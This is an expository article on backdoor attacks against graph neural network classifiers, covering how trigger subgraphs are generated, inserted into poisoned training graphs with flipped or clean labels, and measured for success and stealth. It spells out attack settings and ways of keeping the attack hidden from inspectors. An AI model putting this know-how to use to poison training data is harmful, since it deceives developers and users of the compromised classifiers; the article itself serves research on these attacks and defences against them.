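# Subgraph trigger backdoors in graph classification models

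## Backdoors in models that classify whole graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. A graph classifier takes a whole graph as input and returns a single label, such as "toxic" or "harmless" for the graph of a molecule. A backdoor attack makes the classifier assign a label chosen by the attacker to any graph that contains a particular small subgraph, called the trigger. On ordinary graphs, the model performs almost as well as it would have without the attack. The attacker usually creates the backdoor by inserting the trigger into a small share of the training graphs and changing their labels.

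### Graphs and graph classification

Fraud detection is one example of graph classification. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) takes 658 Bitcoin transactions already labelled licit or illicit and turns each one into a graph. The nodes are the transaction itself and the other transactions that exchanged Bitcoin with it, and an edge between two nodes means that Bitcoin flowed between them. A graph built around one central node like this is called an ego network. The graphs have between 11 and 12 nodes on average. The classifier takes the whole ego network as input and labels the transaction at its centre. The paper uses the same approach to detect fake Twitter accounts, with a user's followers and followees as the nodes.

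A computer stores a graph with $n$ nodes as two tables. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and the entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 if not. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, which describes that node, for example by encoding the type of atom in a molecule. Some datasets have no features, so researchers have to create them. Zhang and colleagues used each node's degree, the number of edges it has. An attacker who rewires edges in such a graph therefore usually changes $X$ as well as $A$.

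Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Yet Effective*, regard whole-graph classification as a harder target for a backdoor than node classification, in which the model labels each node in a graph. An attacker on a graph classifier has to shift the representation of the entire graph, whereas an attacker on a node classifier can work near the target node.

### Graph neural networks

Most current graph classifiers are graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN first computes a vector for every node and then merges these vectors into one vector for the graph. In the notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, each node $v$ starts with its own features, $h_v^{(0)} = X_v$, and layer $k$ then updates it in two steps:

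$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. After one layer, a node's vector depends on the node and its neighbours, and after $k$ layers it depends on everything within $k$ steps. A GNN has no separate component that searches for subgraphs, so a trigger affects the output only through the vectors of its own nodes and of nodes within a few steps of them.

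After the last layer, $K$, a readout function turns the node vectors into a graph vector, $h_G = \text{READOUT}(\{h_v^{(K)}\})$, and a final classifier converts this vector into a score for each label. The readout can be as simple as a sum, a mean or a maximum over all nodes. Suppose one graph ends up with two nodes of type a and two of type b, and another with one of each. A mean gives the same result for both because the proportions are equal, and so does a maximum because it depends only on which types occur. A sum gives different results. Xu and colleagues show that the same holds when a node aggregates its neighbours' vectors. For a trigger of $t$ nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes, a mean readout gives the trigger nodes a weight of $t/n$. Three trigger nodes make up a quarter of the average in a 12-node transaction graph but only about 5% of it in a graph of 63 nodes, the typical size in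 the Twitter dataset.

Five architectures recur in the backdoor experiments. They differ mostly in the aggregation step.

- In a graph convolutional network (GCN), as Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, define it, each layer averages a node's vector with those of its neighbours, scales the terms by the nodes' degrees, and applies one weight matrix to all nodes: $H^{(l+1)} = \sigma(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)})$, where $\tilde{A}$ is $A$ plus an edge from each node to itself, $\tilde{D}$ holds the degrees and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function.
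- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues sums the neighbours where GCN averages them, and passes the result through a small neural network: $h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}\left((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\right)$.
- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, draws a fixed number of neighbours at random, aggregates only those, and appends the result to the node's own vector.
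- A graph attention network (GAT) learns a weight for each neighbour, so that two neighbours of the same node can count differently; it comes from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*.
- SAGPool changes the pooling instead. Lee, Lee and Kang (2019), in *Self-Attention Graph Pooling*, use a graph convolution to score the nodes, keep only the top-scoring share, and then read out the mean and the maximum of what remains.

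Xu and colleagues proved that GIN can distinguish any two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test distinguishes. This test is a classical procedure for checking whether two graphs have the same structure, and no GNN that works by neighbour aggregation can distinguish graphs that the test cannot. GCN and GraphSAGE are less powerful than the test and cannot tell some quite simple graphs apart.

Graph classifiers are trained like other neural networks. The developer starts with a list of labeled graphs, $(G_1, y_1), \dots, (G_N, y_N)$. The training program draws a random batch, computes a loss that grows as the predictions depart from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. Label-changing attacks depend on the fact that nothing in this procedure checks whether a label is correct.

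### Planting the backdoor

Backdoor attacks spread to graph models from image recognition. As Zhang and colleagues recount, the 2017 BadNets attack by Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a target label chosen by the attacker. A network trained on those images then gave the target label to any image with the patch. In June 2020, two groups posted papers that applied the idea to graphs, with a subgraph in place of the patch. Each group described its attack as the first backdoor attack on GNNs.

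Zhang and colleagues' version is the simpler of the two. The attacker generates one random subgraph as the trigger and samples some of the training graphs (5% by default). In each sampled graph, called the host graph, the attacker rewires some of the nodes to form the trigger and changes the graph's label to the target label, which is "licit" for the Bitcoin data. The developer unknowingly trains on the mixture of clean and poisoned graphs. Because the poisoned graphs share the trigger, the network can fit their labels by associating the trigger with the target label. Later, the attacker inserts the trigger into the graph of a fraudulent transaction, and the model tends to classify it as licit.

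The Bitcoin training set contains 438 graphs, so a poisoning rate of 5% means poisoning about 22 of them. Zhang and colleagues draw these graphs at random from both classes, which are equal in size, so about half of the 22 already have the target label, licit. Only about 11 graphs in the training set therefore end up with a false label.

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) describes the other attack, GTA. It uses a small neural network that takes part of the host graph and generates a trigger to fit it, with both edges and node features, so the trigger varies from graph to graph. The attack works on node classification as well as on whole graphs. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) treats the two papers as pioneering works. According to *BadImplant* (2026), almost all existing backdoor attacks on graph classification still insert their triggers by replacing a subgraph of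 the host, as these two do.

Both attacks have the same two goals. Write $f_c$ for the clean model, $f_b$ for the backdoored one, $y_t$ for the target label and $G_{g_t}$ for a graph $G$ after the attacker has inserted the trigger $g_t$. The attacker would like

$$f_b(G_{g_t}) = y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_b(G) = f_c(G)$$

for every graph $G$. The first equation is the point of the attack. The second keeps it hidden, since a developer who tests the model on clean validation data and finds poor accuracy may never deploy it.

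Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter and relabel some of the training graphs, and who can later insert the trigger into test graphs, such as the attacker's own. The attacker does not run the training and does not need to know which architecture the developer uses. Malicious users could, for example, submit poisoned graphs to a crowdsourced dataset. This threat model is now the usual one for graph classification. Wang and colleagues adopt a stricter version in which the attacker cannot change any labels.

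Xi and colleagues instead assume that the attacker supplies the model. The attacker alters the parameters of a pre-trained GNN, but not its architecture, and passes it on to a user, who adds a classifier and trains the system further on their own data. The attacker doesn't know what classifier the user will add or how they will train it, but does have a sample of the data from the user's task, often about 1%. This attacker is in a considerably stronger position than the poisoner because they can optimise the parameters directly, so success rates from the two settings are hard to compare. Some papers combine elements of both. In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) describe an attacker who perturbs the parameters of a pre-trained model by using a poisoned and relabelled training set. They call this a gray-box attack.

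### Adversarial examples and unchanged labels

An adversarial example also makes a classifier fail on an altered graph, but the attacker does not tamper with the model. The attacker searches for a change to a test graph's edges that flips the trained classifier's prediction, and must repeat the search for each new graph. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 attack by Dai and colleagues as the main example for graph classification, and note that it has limited success when the attacker does not know the target network. A backdoor attacker must first get bad data into the training set, but can then insert the same trigger into any number of graphs with no further optimisation.

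Xi and colleagues' attack fits this contrast less neatly, because its triggers vary from graph to graph and come from an optimised generator. It still differs from an adversarial example because the attacker tampers with the model beforehand, optimising it together with the generator so that the model responds to the generator's triggers.

Later variants, known as clean-label attacks, insert the trigger only into graphs that already belong to the target class and leave every label unchanged. This helps conceal the attack, because a filter or human inspector may notice a graph with an obviously wrong label. Xu and Picek (2022), in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, reached success rates of about 85% to 98% on two molecule datasets. This is perhaps surprising, since the network could in principle classify such graphs correctly without using the trigger. However, Wang, Zhang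 and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, found that success fell notably when they applied earlier attacks without changing labels. They attribute the drop to the ordinary structure of target-class graphs, which is rich enough to overshadow the trigger during training.

### Measuring success and damage

Two numbers correspond to the attacker's two goals. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test graphs that the backdoored model assigns to the target label. The experimenter takes the $m$ test graphs whose true label is something other than $y_t$, inserts the trigger into each, and counts:

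$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}\left[f_b(G_{i,g_t}) = y_t\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues' printed formula divides by $n$, their symbol for the number of clean test graphs, but their definition in words shows that they mean $m$. Leaving out graphs of the target class matters because a working classifier would give most of them the target label anyway.

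The clean accuracy drop compares the two models on the $n$ clean test graphs:

$$\text{clean accuracy drop} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\left[f_c(G_i) = y_i\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\left[f_b(G_i) = y_i\right]$$

If the clean model classifies 71% of the graphs correctly and the backdoored model 69%, the accuracy drop is two percentage points. A small drop does not show that the attacker has met the second goal, which requires the two models to agree on every clean graph. If the backdoored model corrects ten of the clean model's mistakes and makes ten new ones, the drop is zero even though twenty predictions have changed.

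The attack success rate needs to be compared with the rate at which a clean model assigns the same triggered graphs to the target label, because some of the "successes" would have occurred without a backdoor. In a task with two labels, every mistake a clean model makes on a non-target graph assigns it to the target label. On the Bitcoin data, Zhang and colleagues' clean model misclassifies 40% of the illicit transactions as licit without any trigger. Inserting a trigger also damages the host graph, and that damage alone may cause a clean model to misclassify it.

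## How a trigger subgraph is generated and inserted

Zhang and colleagues describe their attack with four settings: the number of nodes in the trigger, the trigger's density, the method that generates it, and the share of training graphs to poison. One can calculate much about the attack from these settings before training a model, including roughly how many of a host graph's edges the trigger will change.

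### Size and density

A trigger of $t$ nodes has $t(t-1)/2$ pairs of nodes. If $e$ of those pairs have an edge, the trigger density is

$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

so a density of 0 means no edges at all and a density of 1 means that every node connects to every other.

Graph sizes vary a lot between datasets, so Zhang and colleagues set the trigger size as a percentage of the dataset's average number of nodes and round up. Their defaults are a size of 20% and a density of 0.8. The Twitter graphs have 63.1 nodes on average, and 20% of that is 12.6, so the trigger has 13 nodes. Thirteen nodes make 78 pairs, and at a density of 0.8 about 62 of the pairs have an edge. The training set contains 987 graphs, so at the default poisoning rate of 5% the attacker poisons about 49 of them. About 24 of these belong to fake accounts and get a false label.

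The trigger has 13 nodes regardless of the host graph's size, so it makes up half of a 26-node graph but only 6.5% of a 200-node graph. If a host has fewer nodes than the trigger, Zhang and colleagues replace the whole graph with the trigger. The model then classifies only the trigger, and if the attacker uses one fixed trigger, all such graphs become identical.

The same percentages give a very different trigger on the Bitcoin data. The average graph there has 11.53 nodes, and 20% of that is 2.3, which is rounded up to three. A three-node trigger has three possible edges, so its density can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and no single trigger can have the default density of 0.8. Any size setting between about 17.4% and 26% gives the same three-node trigger.

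### Three ways to generate a trigger

Zhang and colleagues argue that a trigger should be rare in clean graphs, so that the model associates it only with the target label. A complete subgraph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, would often be rare enough, but a defender could find it by searching for complete subgraphs. They therefore generate the trigger at random. They use the Erdős–Rényi model by default and compare it with two other standard models from network science.

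The Erdős–Rényi model adds an edge between each of the $t(t-1)/2$ pairs of nodes independently with probability $p$. Setting $p = \rho$ gives the requested density on average, but individual draws can differ from it. For 13 nodes at $\rho = 0.8$, the number of edges has a mean of 62.4 and a standard deviation of 3.5. If a draw has no edges, Zhang and colleagues draw again. With three nodes at $\rho = 0.8$, the result is a triangle in 52% of draws, a path of two edges in 39%, and a single edge plus an unconnected node in the rest.

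The small-world model begins with the $t$ nodes in a ring and joins each one to its $k$ nearest neighbours. It then goes through the edges and, with a fixed probability, moves one end of each to a random node. Rewiring does not change the number of edges, so $k$ alone sets the density. A node with $k$ neighbours connects to a share $k/(t-1)$ of the others, which suggests $k = (t-1)\rho$, and Zhang and colleagues round this up:

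$$k = \lceil (t-1)\rho \rceil$$

They set the rewiring probability to 0.8, which leaves only about a fifth of the edges in place, so the trigger keeps little of the ring's structure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small-world triggers resemble the subgraphs of natural networks more than Erdős–Rényi triggers do, but with most of the edges rewired at random, the resemblance may be slight.

Preferential attachment grows the trigger one node at a time. It starts with $k$ nodes and no edges. Each new node then connects to $k$ existing nodes, and it is more likely to choose a node that already has many edges. The first new node has no choice, because exactly $k$ nodes exist, and after that the early nodes tend to become hubs. The process adds $t-k$ nodes with $k$ edges each, so the finished trigger has $k(t-k)$ edges. To get the requested density, the attacker needs

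$$k(t-k) = \rho\,\frac{t(t-1)}{2}$$

This is a quadratic equation in $k$. Zhang and colleagues take its smaller root and round up:

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{t - \sqrt{t^2 - 2t(t-1)\rho}}{2} \right\rceil$$

The expression under the square root must not be negative, which requires $t^2 \ge 2t(t-1)\rho$, or

$$\rho \le \frac{t}{2(t-1)}$$

Density is limited because a larger $k$ gives each new node more edges but also leaves more starting nodes with no edges between them. The number of edges, $k(t-k)$, therefore peaks at $k = t/2$, where about half of all pairs have an edge. The limit is 0.54 for 13 nodes and 0.75 for three. Since the default density of 0.8 is above the limit on every dataset that Zhang and colleagues use, they compare the three generators at $\rho = 0.4$.

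### The densities that the generators actually produce

When set to a density of 0.4, the three generators do not all produce triggers of the same density, because two of the formulas round $k$ up to a whole number. A density of 0.4 would require 31.2 edges in the 13-node Twitter trigger.

Preferential attachment gives $k = \lceil 3.18 \rceil = 4$, hence $4 \times 9 = 36$ edges and a density of 0.46. The *barabasi_albert_graph* function in NetworkX, a Python graph library, gives the same total. It starts from a star of $k+1$ nodes, which the procedure above produces in its first step.

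The small-world formula gives $k = \lceil 4.8 \rceil = 5$. A node in a ring has as many neighbours on its left as on its right, so it cannot have exactly five nearest ones. When $k$ is odd, NetworkX's *watts_strogatz_graph* joins each node to $k-1$ neighbours instead. The trigger therefore has $13 \times 4/2 = 26$ edges and a density of 0.33, although the attacker rounded $k$ up to reach at least 0.4. Zhang and colleagues list NetworkX 2.4 among the requirements for their published code, so this reduction of odd $k$ probably affected their triggers too.

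The table gives the same calculation for all three datasets at the default trigger size. The third, COLLAB, is a standard benchmark of 5,000 graphs. Each graph shows a physicist's network of co-authors and is labeled with the physicist's field.

| Dataset | Trigger nodes | Erdős–Rényi (average) | Small-world | Preferential attachment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin | 3 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.67 |
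| Twitter | 13 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| COLLAB | 15 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The three models produce triggers of similar density on COLLAB but very different densities on Bitcoin. The Erdős–Rényi average rises to 0.51 because the attacker discards draws without edges, which make up more than a fifth of all draws at this size and density. Preferential attachment always produces a path of two edges. For the small-world model, the formula gives $k = 1$. The source code of NetworkX (2026) halves $k$ and rounds down to get the number of neighbours to join on each side, so a direct call to the function would return three unconnected nodes. Zhang and colleagues report a small-world result on Bitcoin, so either their code handles this case differently or the "trigger" in that experiment consisted of deleting any edges between three random nodes.

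The Erdős–Rényi figures in the table are averages, but an attacker with a fixed trigger uses a single draw. On Twitter the standard deviation is 4.3 edges, so a draw could easily have 27 edges or 35. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the generators at "density 0.4", which favoured Erdős–Rényi, is therefore partly a comparison of triggers with different numbers of edges.

### Insertion by replacement

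To insert the trigger, Zhang and colleagues sample $t$ of the host graph's nodes uniformly at random and match them at random to the trigger's $t$ nodes. They then replace all edges among the sampled nodes with the trigger's edges. The host's other edges and its number of nodes don't change.

Suppose the trigger is a path a–b–c and the sampled host nodes are 2, 5 and 9, with only the edge 2–9 among them. If a maps to 2, b to 5 and c to 9, the attacker adds the edges 2–5 and 5–9 and deletes 2–9. This changes three node pairs, although the host gains only one edge overall.

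Replacing the edges among the sampled nodes with the trigger's edges can break the rule used to build the graph. In a Twitter ego network, every other account follows or is followed by the account at the centre. The 13 sampled nodes include the centre in about a fifth of average-sized graphs. If the trigger then has no edge between the centre and another sampled account, the replacement deletes the link that put that account in the graph.

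Other researchers have kept the procedure and changed details. Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, used the same random matching and overwriting, with all three generators, to produce poisoned graphs for testing a detector. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *GRAPHCLOAK*, overwrote the features of the sampled nodes as well as their edges. They wanted to stop others from training useful models on private graph data, so they gave each class its own trigger and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on that data comes to depend on the triggers and does badly on clean graphs, which have none. *BadImplant* describes the attack of Xi and colleagues as replacing the part of the host that is most similar to the trigger, which would tend to reduce the number of edges changed.

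### Insertion by attachment

The alternative is to leave the host's edges alone and add the trigger as new nodes. *BadImplant* generates an Erdős–Rényi trigger, adds all of its nodes and edges to the host, and by default joins the two with a single edge to a randomly chosen host node. The paper also tests two to five connecting edges. The new nodes need features. If the dataset has node features, *BadImplant* draws random values between the minimum and maximum, and otherwise it uses each node's degree. (The paper calls this method "injection", a word that Zhang and colleagues use for replacement.)

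Attachment deletes nothing, but it can alter the graph as a whole more than replacement does. For example, a 63-node Twitter graph with the dataset's average density of 0.523 has about 1,021 edges. Replacement with the 13-node trigger keeps the graph at 63 nodes and raises its density to about 0.53. Attachment of the same trigger enlarges the graph to 76 nodes and lowers its density to about 0.38, because very few of the new pairs of host and trigger nodes are joined by an edge. The effect is different on sparse graphs, such as the Reddit discussion threads used in *BadImplant*, which average 391 nodes and 457 edges. With the paper's default settings for that dataset, a trigger size of 10% and a density of 0.2, the trigger adds about 150 edges, a third of the average thread's original number.

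Some attacks on node classifiers also attach their triggers to the host graph. *BadGCL* (2026), which targets models that learn from a sequence of graph datasets, joins a small group of new nodes to an existing "anchor" node. An optimiser learns a score for each possible trigger edge and keeps the edges whose probability exceeds 0.5, rather than drawing them at random. The attacker still chooses the number of trigger nodes and a target density beforehand, as with random triggers.

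### How many edges replacement changes

The number of edges that replacement changes depends on both the host and the trigger. The formulas in this part follow arithmetically from the definitions and are not results from a paper.

Let $d$ be the density of the host. Because the attacker samples the host nodes uniformly at random, any given pair among them has an edge with probability $d$. The trigger has an edge at that pair with probability $\rho$, independently of the host. Replacement adds an edge if the trigger has one and the host does not, which happens with probability $\rho(1-d)$. It deletes an edge if the host has one and the trigger does not, with probability $d(1-\rho)$. Over all pairs, the expected number of changed edges is

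$$\frac{t(t-1)}{2}\,\big[\rho(1-d) + d(1-\rho)\big]$$

and the expected net change, additions minus deletions, simplifies to

$$\frac{t(t-1)}{2}\,(\rho - d)$$

Both formulas are linear in $d$, so substituting a dataset's average density gives the correct average over its graphs, provided each graph has at least $t$ nodes. With the default settings, the formulas give the following values.

| Dataset | Host density | Pairs in trigger | Edges added | Edges deleted | Total changed | Net change |
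| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin | 0.342 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | +1.4 |
| Twitter | 0.523 | 78 | 29.8 | 8.2 | 37.9 | +21.6 |
| COLLAB | 0.510 | 105 | 41.2 | 10.7 | 51.9 | +30.5 |

A trigger with $t$ nodes can change at most $t(t-1)/2$ edges, a limit that Zhang and colleagues use when they analyse a defence. On the Twitter dataset, the expected number of changed edges is just under half that maximum.

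On Twitter, where $d$ is close to one half, the expected number of changed edges hardly depends on the trigger density $\rho$. It is about 40 at $\rho = 0.1$, 39 at $\rho = 0.523$ and 37 at $\rho = 1$. The net change does vary with $\rho$, from a loss of 33 edges at $\rho = 0.1$ to zero at $\rho = 0.523$ and a gain of 37 at $\rho = 1$. If attack success rises with trigger density on such a dataset, the cause cannot be a larger number of altered edges.

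Inserting a trigger adds a larger share of edges to molecular graphs because they are sparse. Downer and colleagues report that the 188 chemical compounds in the MUTAG dataset average 17.93 nodes and 19.79 edges, a density of about 0.13. A 20% trigger has four nodes and therefore six node pairs. At a trigger density of 0.8, replacing the existing edges among those nodes adds a net four edges, a fifth of the molecule's total, and deletes almost none. The 13-node trigger on Twitter increases the graph's edge count by only about 2%.

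Liu and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. When they inserted triggers of density 0.6, the average number of edges rose by 4.8% on PROTEINS, a sparse dataset of protein structures, and fell by 0.1% on IMDB-BINARY, which contains networks of film actors. IMDB-BINARY has a density of about 0.5 by the definition used here, close to that of the trigger. Liu and colleagues report 0.245 because they divide by the square of the number of nodes. They take the small changes as evidence that simple graph statistics would not expose the triggers. But an insertion can alter many edges and leave the total almost unchanged, so these results are weak evidence about whether a finer test would expose them.

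Downer and colleagues propose one such test, the variance of the node degrees within a graph. They expect a trigger to raise this variance because they treat the new degrees as the old degrees plus the trigger's. This sum is accurate for attachment, at the few host nodes where the trigger joins, and nearly accurate for replacement in a sparse molecule. In a dense graph, replacement also deletes edges, so the variance may not rise.

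All of this assumes that the attacker picks host nodes at random. Under any other rule, $d$ has to be the density among the chosen nodes. For example, if the 13 nodes already form a complete subgraph, a trigger of density 0.8 adds no edges and deletes about 16.

### From changed edges to a changed prediction

Because Zhang and colleagues use degrees as node features, replacement changes the features of the trigger nodes as well as their edges.

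In the earlier example of a 63-node Twitter graph of average density, each of the 13 trigger nodes gains $12 \times (0.8 - 0.523) \approx 3.3$ edges on average. If we assume for simplicity that all nodes start with about the average degree, 32.4, this raises each trigger node's feature by about 10%. The other 50 nodes keep their degrees.

In the first layer of a GIN, every node sums the features of its neighbours. In the clean graph, this sum is about 1,050 for a typical node. After the trigger is inserted, a trigger node has more neighbours, and about ten of them are trigger nodes whose degrees have also risen, so its sum grows by about 140, or 13%. A host node outside the trigger has about seven trigger nodes among its neighbours, so its sum grows by about 2%. After one layer, the trigger has affected nearly every node, but the 13 trigger nodes much more than the rest. Further layers spread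 and mix these differences.

The readout then merges all the node vectors. The sum of the degrees alone would be a poor signal of the trigger. It would rise by twice the net edge change, or about 43, whereas one extra account with an average number of links would add about 65, and clean Twitter graphs differ by far more than one account. However, the layers of a GIN are nonlinear, and training can adjust them so that a node's vector changes sharply when its own degree and its neighbours' degrees stand in a particular relation. A sum readout then in effect counts these nodes, and the more there are, the more the graph vector moves towards the region that the classifier assigns to the target label.

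The attack does not require the model to recognise the trigger's exact shape. Two independent Erdős–Rényi draws with 13 nodes and $\rho = 0.8$ have the same shape, ignoring node numbering, less than once in a thousand times. But nearly all draws have between 55 and 70 edges and raise the degrees of 13 nodes by similar amounts. A model that has learned to respond to the raised degrees would respond to either draw.

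These models cannot distinguish some shapes. For example, if nodes have no features other than their degrees, a network that works by neighbour aggregation computes identical vectors for a ring of six nodes and for two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours, so every node receives the same inputs at every layer. The Weisfeiler–Lehman test cannot distinguish the two graphs either.

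On Bitcoin, even a model that recognised shapes perfectly could hardly identify the trigger by its shape, because clean graphs already contain many triangles. A graph of average size and density has about 21 edges. Ten or eleven link the central transaction to the others, and each of the remaining ten joins two of the centre's neighbours, completing a triangle. The trigger adds between one and two edges among three randomly chosen nodes, and the model has to detect the statistical traces of this small excess in a graph of about a dozen nodes.

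A trigger can affect the model through more than node degrees. When nodes have features of their own, such as the type of atom in a molecule, replacement as Zhang and colleagues define it changes only $A$ and leaves $X$ unchanged. A carbon atom that gains an edge to an oxygen atom then includes oxygen in its sum. In a GCN, which scales each neighbour's contribution by the degrees of both nodes, the extra edge also reduces the weight of the carbon atom's other neighbours. Attachment changes the host's nodes very little at first, because only the node at the connecting edge gains a neighbour, and after $k$ layers the trigger's influence has reached at most $k$ steps into the host. But the new nodes enter the readout directly. In the 76-node graph from the earlier example, they make up 17% of a mean readout, regardless of what passes along the connecting edge.

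## Experiments that vary trigger size, density and poisoning rate

Researchers usually study trigger size, density or poisoning rate by varying one and keeping the others at their defaults. They train a new backdoored model at each value and measure its attack success and clean accuracy. This shows how changing a setting helps or hurts the attacker, but it is less good at showing why, because changing one setting usually changes other things too. For example, adding nodes to a trigger at a fixed density also adds edges.

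Zhang and colleagues varied trigger size, trigger density and poisoning rate on Bitcoin, Twitter and COLLAB, using a GIN and defaults of 20% size, 0.8 density and 5% poisoning. At the defaults, the attack succeeds on 78% of the non-target test graphs on Bitcoin, 82% on Twitter and about 75% on COLLAB. Success rises with each of the three settings. They explain all three increases by saying that a larger, denser or more frequent trigger makes the network more likely to associate the trigger with the target label. This explanation does little more than restate the result, and later experiments suggest that the three settings work in different ways.

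### Trigger size

On Twitter, enlarging the trigger from 20% to 30% of the average graph size raises the attack's success rate from 82% to 90%, so it succeeds on about 20 more of the 245 fake accounts in the test set. The trigger grows from 13 nodes to 19 and from 78 node pairs to 171. Replacing part of a host graph with the larger trigger more than doubles the expected number of changed edges, from 38 to 83.

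It is unclear whether a larger trigger reduces clean accuracy more. Zhang and colleagues give a loss of 0.03 for the 30% trigger in their introduction, but they give the same loss for the 20% trigger in their results. In their tables, the clean model has an accuracy of 0.71, and the model backdoored with the 20% trigger has 0.69 in two tables and 0.67 in a third, which are losses of 0.02 and 0.04. The loss is therefore a few percentage points at either trigger size.

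Some of the increase in attack success with larger triggers may also be unrelated to the backdoor, because a larger trigger changes more of the host graph and may make a clean model misclassify it too. Zhang and colleagues tested a clean model on triggered graphs only at the default trigger size. A larger trigger also replaces more of the small host graphs entirely, and it should be easy to train a network to assign one label to many copies of the same graph.

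In their 2021 work on explainability-based attacks, Xu and colleagues varied the trigger size from 5% to 20% and kept the density at 0.8 and the poisoning rate at 5%. They tested GIN and GraphSAGE on Mutagenicity, which contains 4,337 molecules, and facebook_ct1, which contains 995 graphs of activity among Facebook users. The attack success rate rose steadily with trigger size for both models on both datasets. At 20%, with randomly chosen host nodes, it reached 98.24% on Mutagenicity and 100% on facebook_ct1 with GIN, but only 79.73% and 64.23% with GraphSAGE. Xu's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Connecting the dots*, reports the same experiment, so it does not count as a second confirmation.

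These graphs are much sparser than the Twitter ones, with densities of about 0.07 and 0.06, so a dense trigger stands out far more. In an average Mutagenicity molecule, which has only 31 edges, a 5% trigger has about two nodes and adds at most one edge, while a 20% trigger has six or seven nodes and adds a net 11 to 15 edges. On facebook_ct1, the net addition grows from about 7 edges to about 127, nearly half the average graph's original edge count. The rise in attack success is unsurprising, since the sweep runs from a barely visible change to a drastic one.

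Larger triggers do not always make an attack more successful. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence, but it also tests several attacks with no defence in place, including the random-subgraph attack described above. It varies trigger size from 5% to 50% on four datasets. Success rose with trigger size where it started low and showed no clear pattern where it was already high.

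A ceiling effect, where an attack that already works on nearly every graph has no room to improve, seems to explain only some of their numbers. Their example of a dataset with low success is PROTEINS, yet at the default trigger size of 20% the random trigger succeeds on 96.34% of graphs there, more than on any of the other three datasets. Most of the rise on PROTEINS must therefore happen below 20%. On COLLAB and AIDS, a dataset of small molecules, success at the default size is only 77.49% and 80.86%, so a ceiling can't be the reason if size makes no consistent difference on those two datasets.

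Another problem is that the same percentage produces triggers of very different sizes on different datasets. COLLAB graphs have 73 nodes on average, so a sweep from 5% to 50% covers triggers of about 4 to 37 nodes. Fingerprint, the fourth dataset, has graphs of about eight nodes, so the same sweep runs from 0.4 nodes, before rounding, to four. A single node has no internal edges and no density, so the lower end of the sweep on Fingerprint hardly tests a subgraph trigger. On Bitcoin, sizes of 10%, 20% and 30% correspond to two, three and four nodes.

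Some attacks need only a few nodes. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) tests triggers of one, two and three nodes at a poisoning rate of 3%, without changing any training labels. Success rises with each added node and comes close to 100% at three. *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026), which attacks large pre-trained graph models, reports that success rises as the trigger grows from 1 node to 15. However, that attack only has to change the label of one node, so the result is weak evidence of how large a trigger must be to change the label of a whole graph.

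### Trigger density and host density

In Zhang and colleagues' density sweep on the Twitter graphs, attack success rises with trigger density, even though dense triggers change no more edges than sparse ones. The number of edges changed therefore cannot explain why denser triggers work better. The obvious candidate is the net change in edges. Sparse triggers remove edges from the host graph overall and dense ones add them, so the nodes of a denser trigger have higher degrees, and these degrees are also the node features.

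Zhang and colleagues also varied the density of the host graphs by randomly deleting edges from the Twitter graphs, bringing the average density to values between 0.1 and 0.5. They inserted a trigger with a density of 0.3 and the default size. Attack success tended to fall as the host graphs became denser, with a local minimum where the host density equalled the trigger density. According to the researchers, this dip occurs because a network has trouble distinguishing the trigger from other subgraphs of the same density.

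The edge-change formula can be used to check this explanation. The table applies it to a 63-node graph and a 13-node trigger with density 0.3. The last column gives the average change in a trigger node's degree as a share of the host's average degree.

| Host density | Edges changed | Net change in edges | Change in degree of trigger nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 26.5 | +15.6 | +39% |
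| 0.2 | 29.6 | +7.8 | +10% |
| 0.3 | 32.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 35.9 | −7.8 | −5% |
| 0.5 | 39.0 | −15.6 | −8% |

The number of changed edges rises with host density while attack success falls, so again it cannot be driving success. The net change in edges explains the dip at a host density of 0.3 but not the downward trend, because it is equally large at 0.1 and 0.5. The relative change in degree explains both, since it is very large in the sparsest hosts, zero where trigger and host densities match, and modest in the densest hosts. Two or three extra edges make a node conspicuous when its neighbours have six edges each, but much less so when they have thirty.

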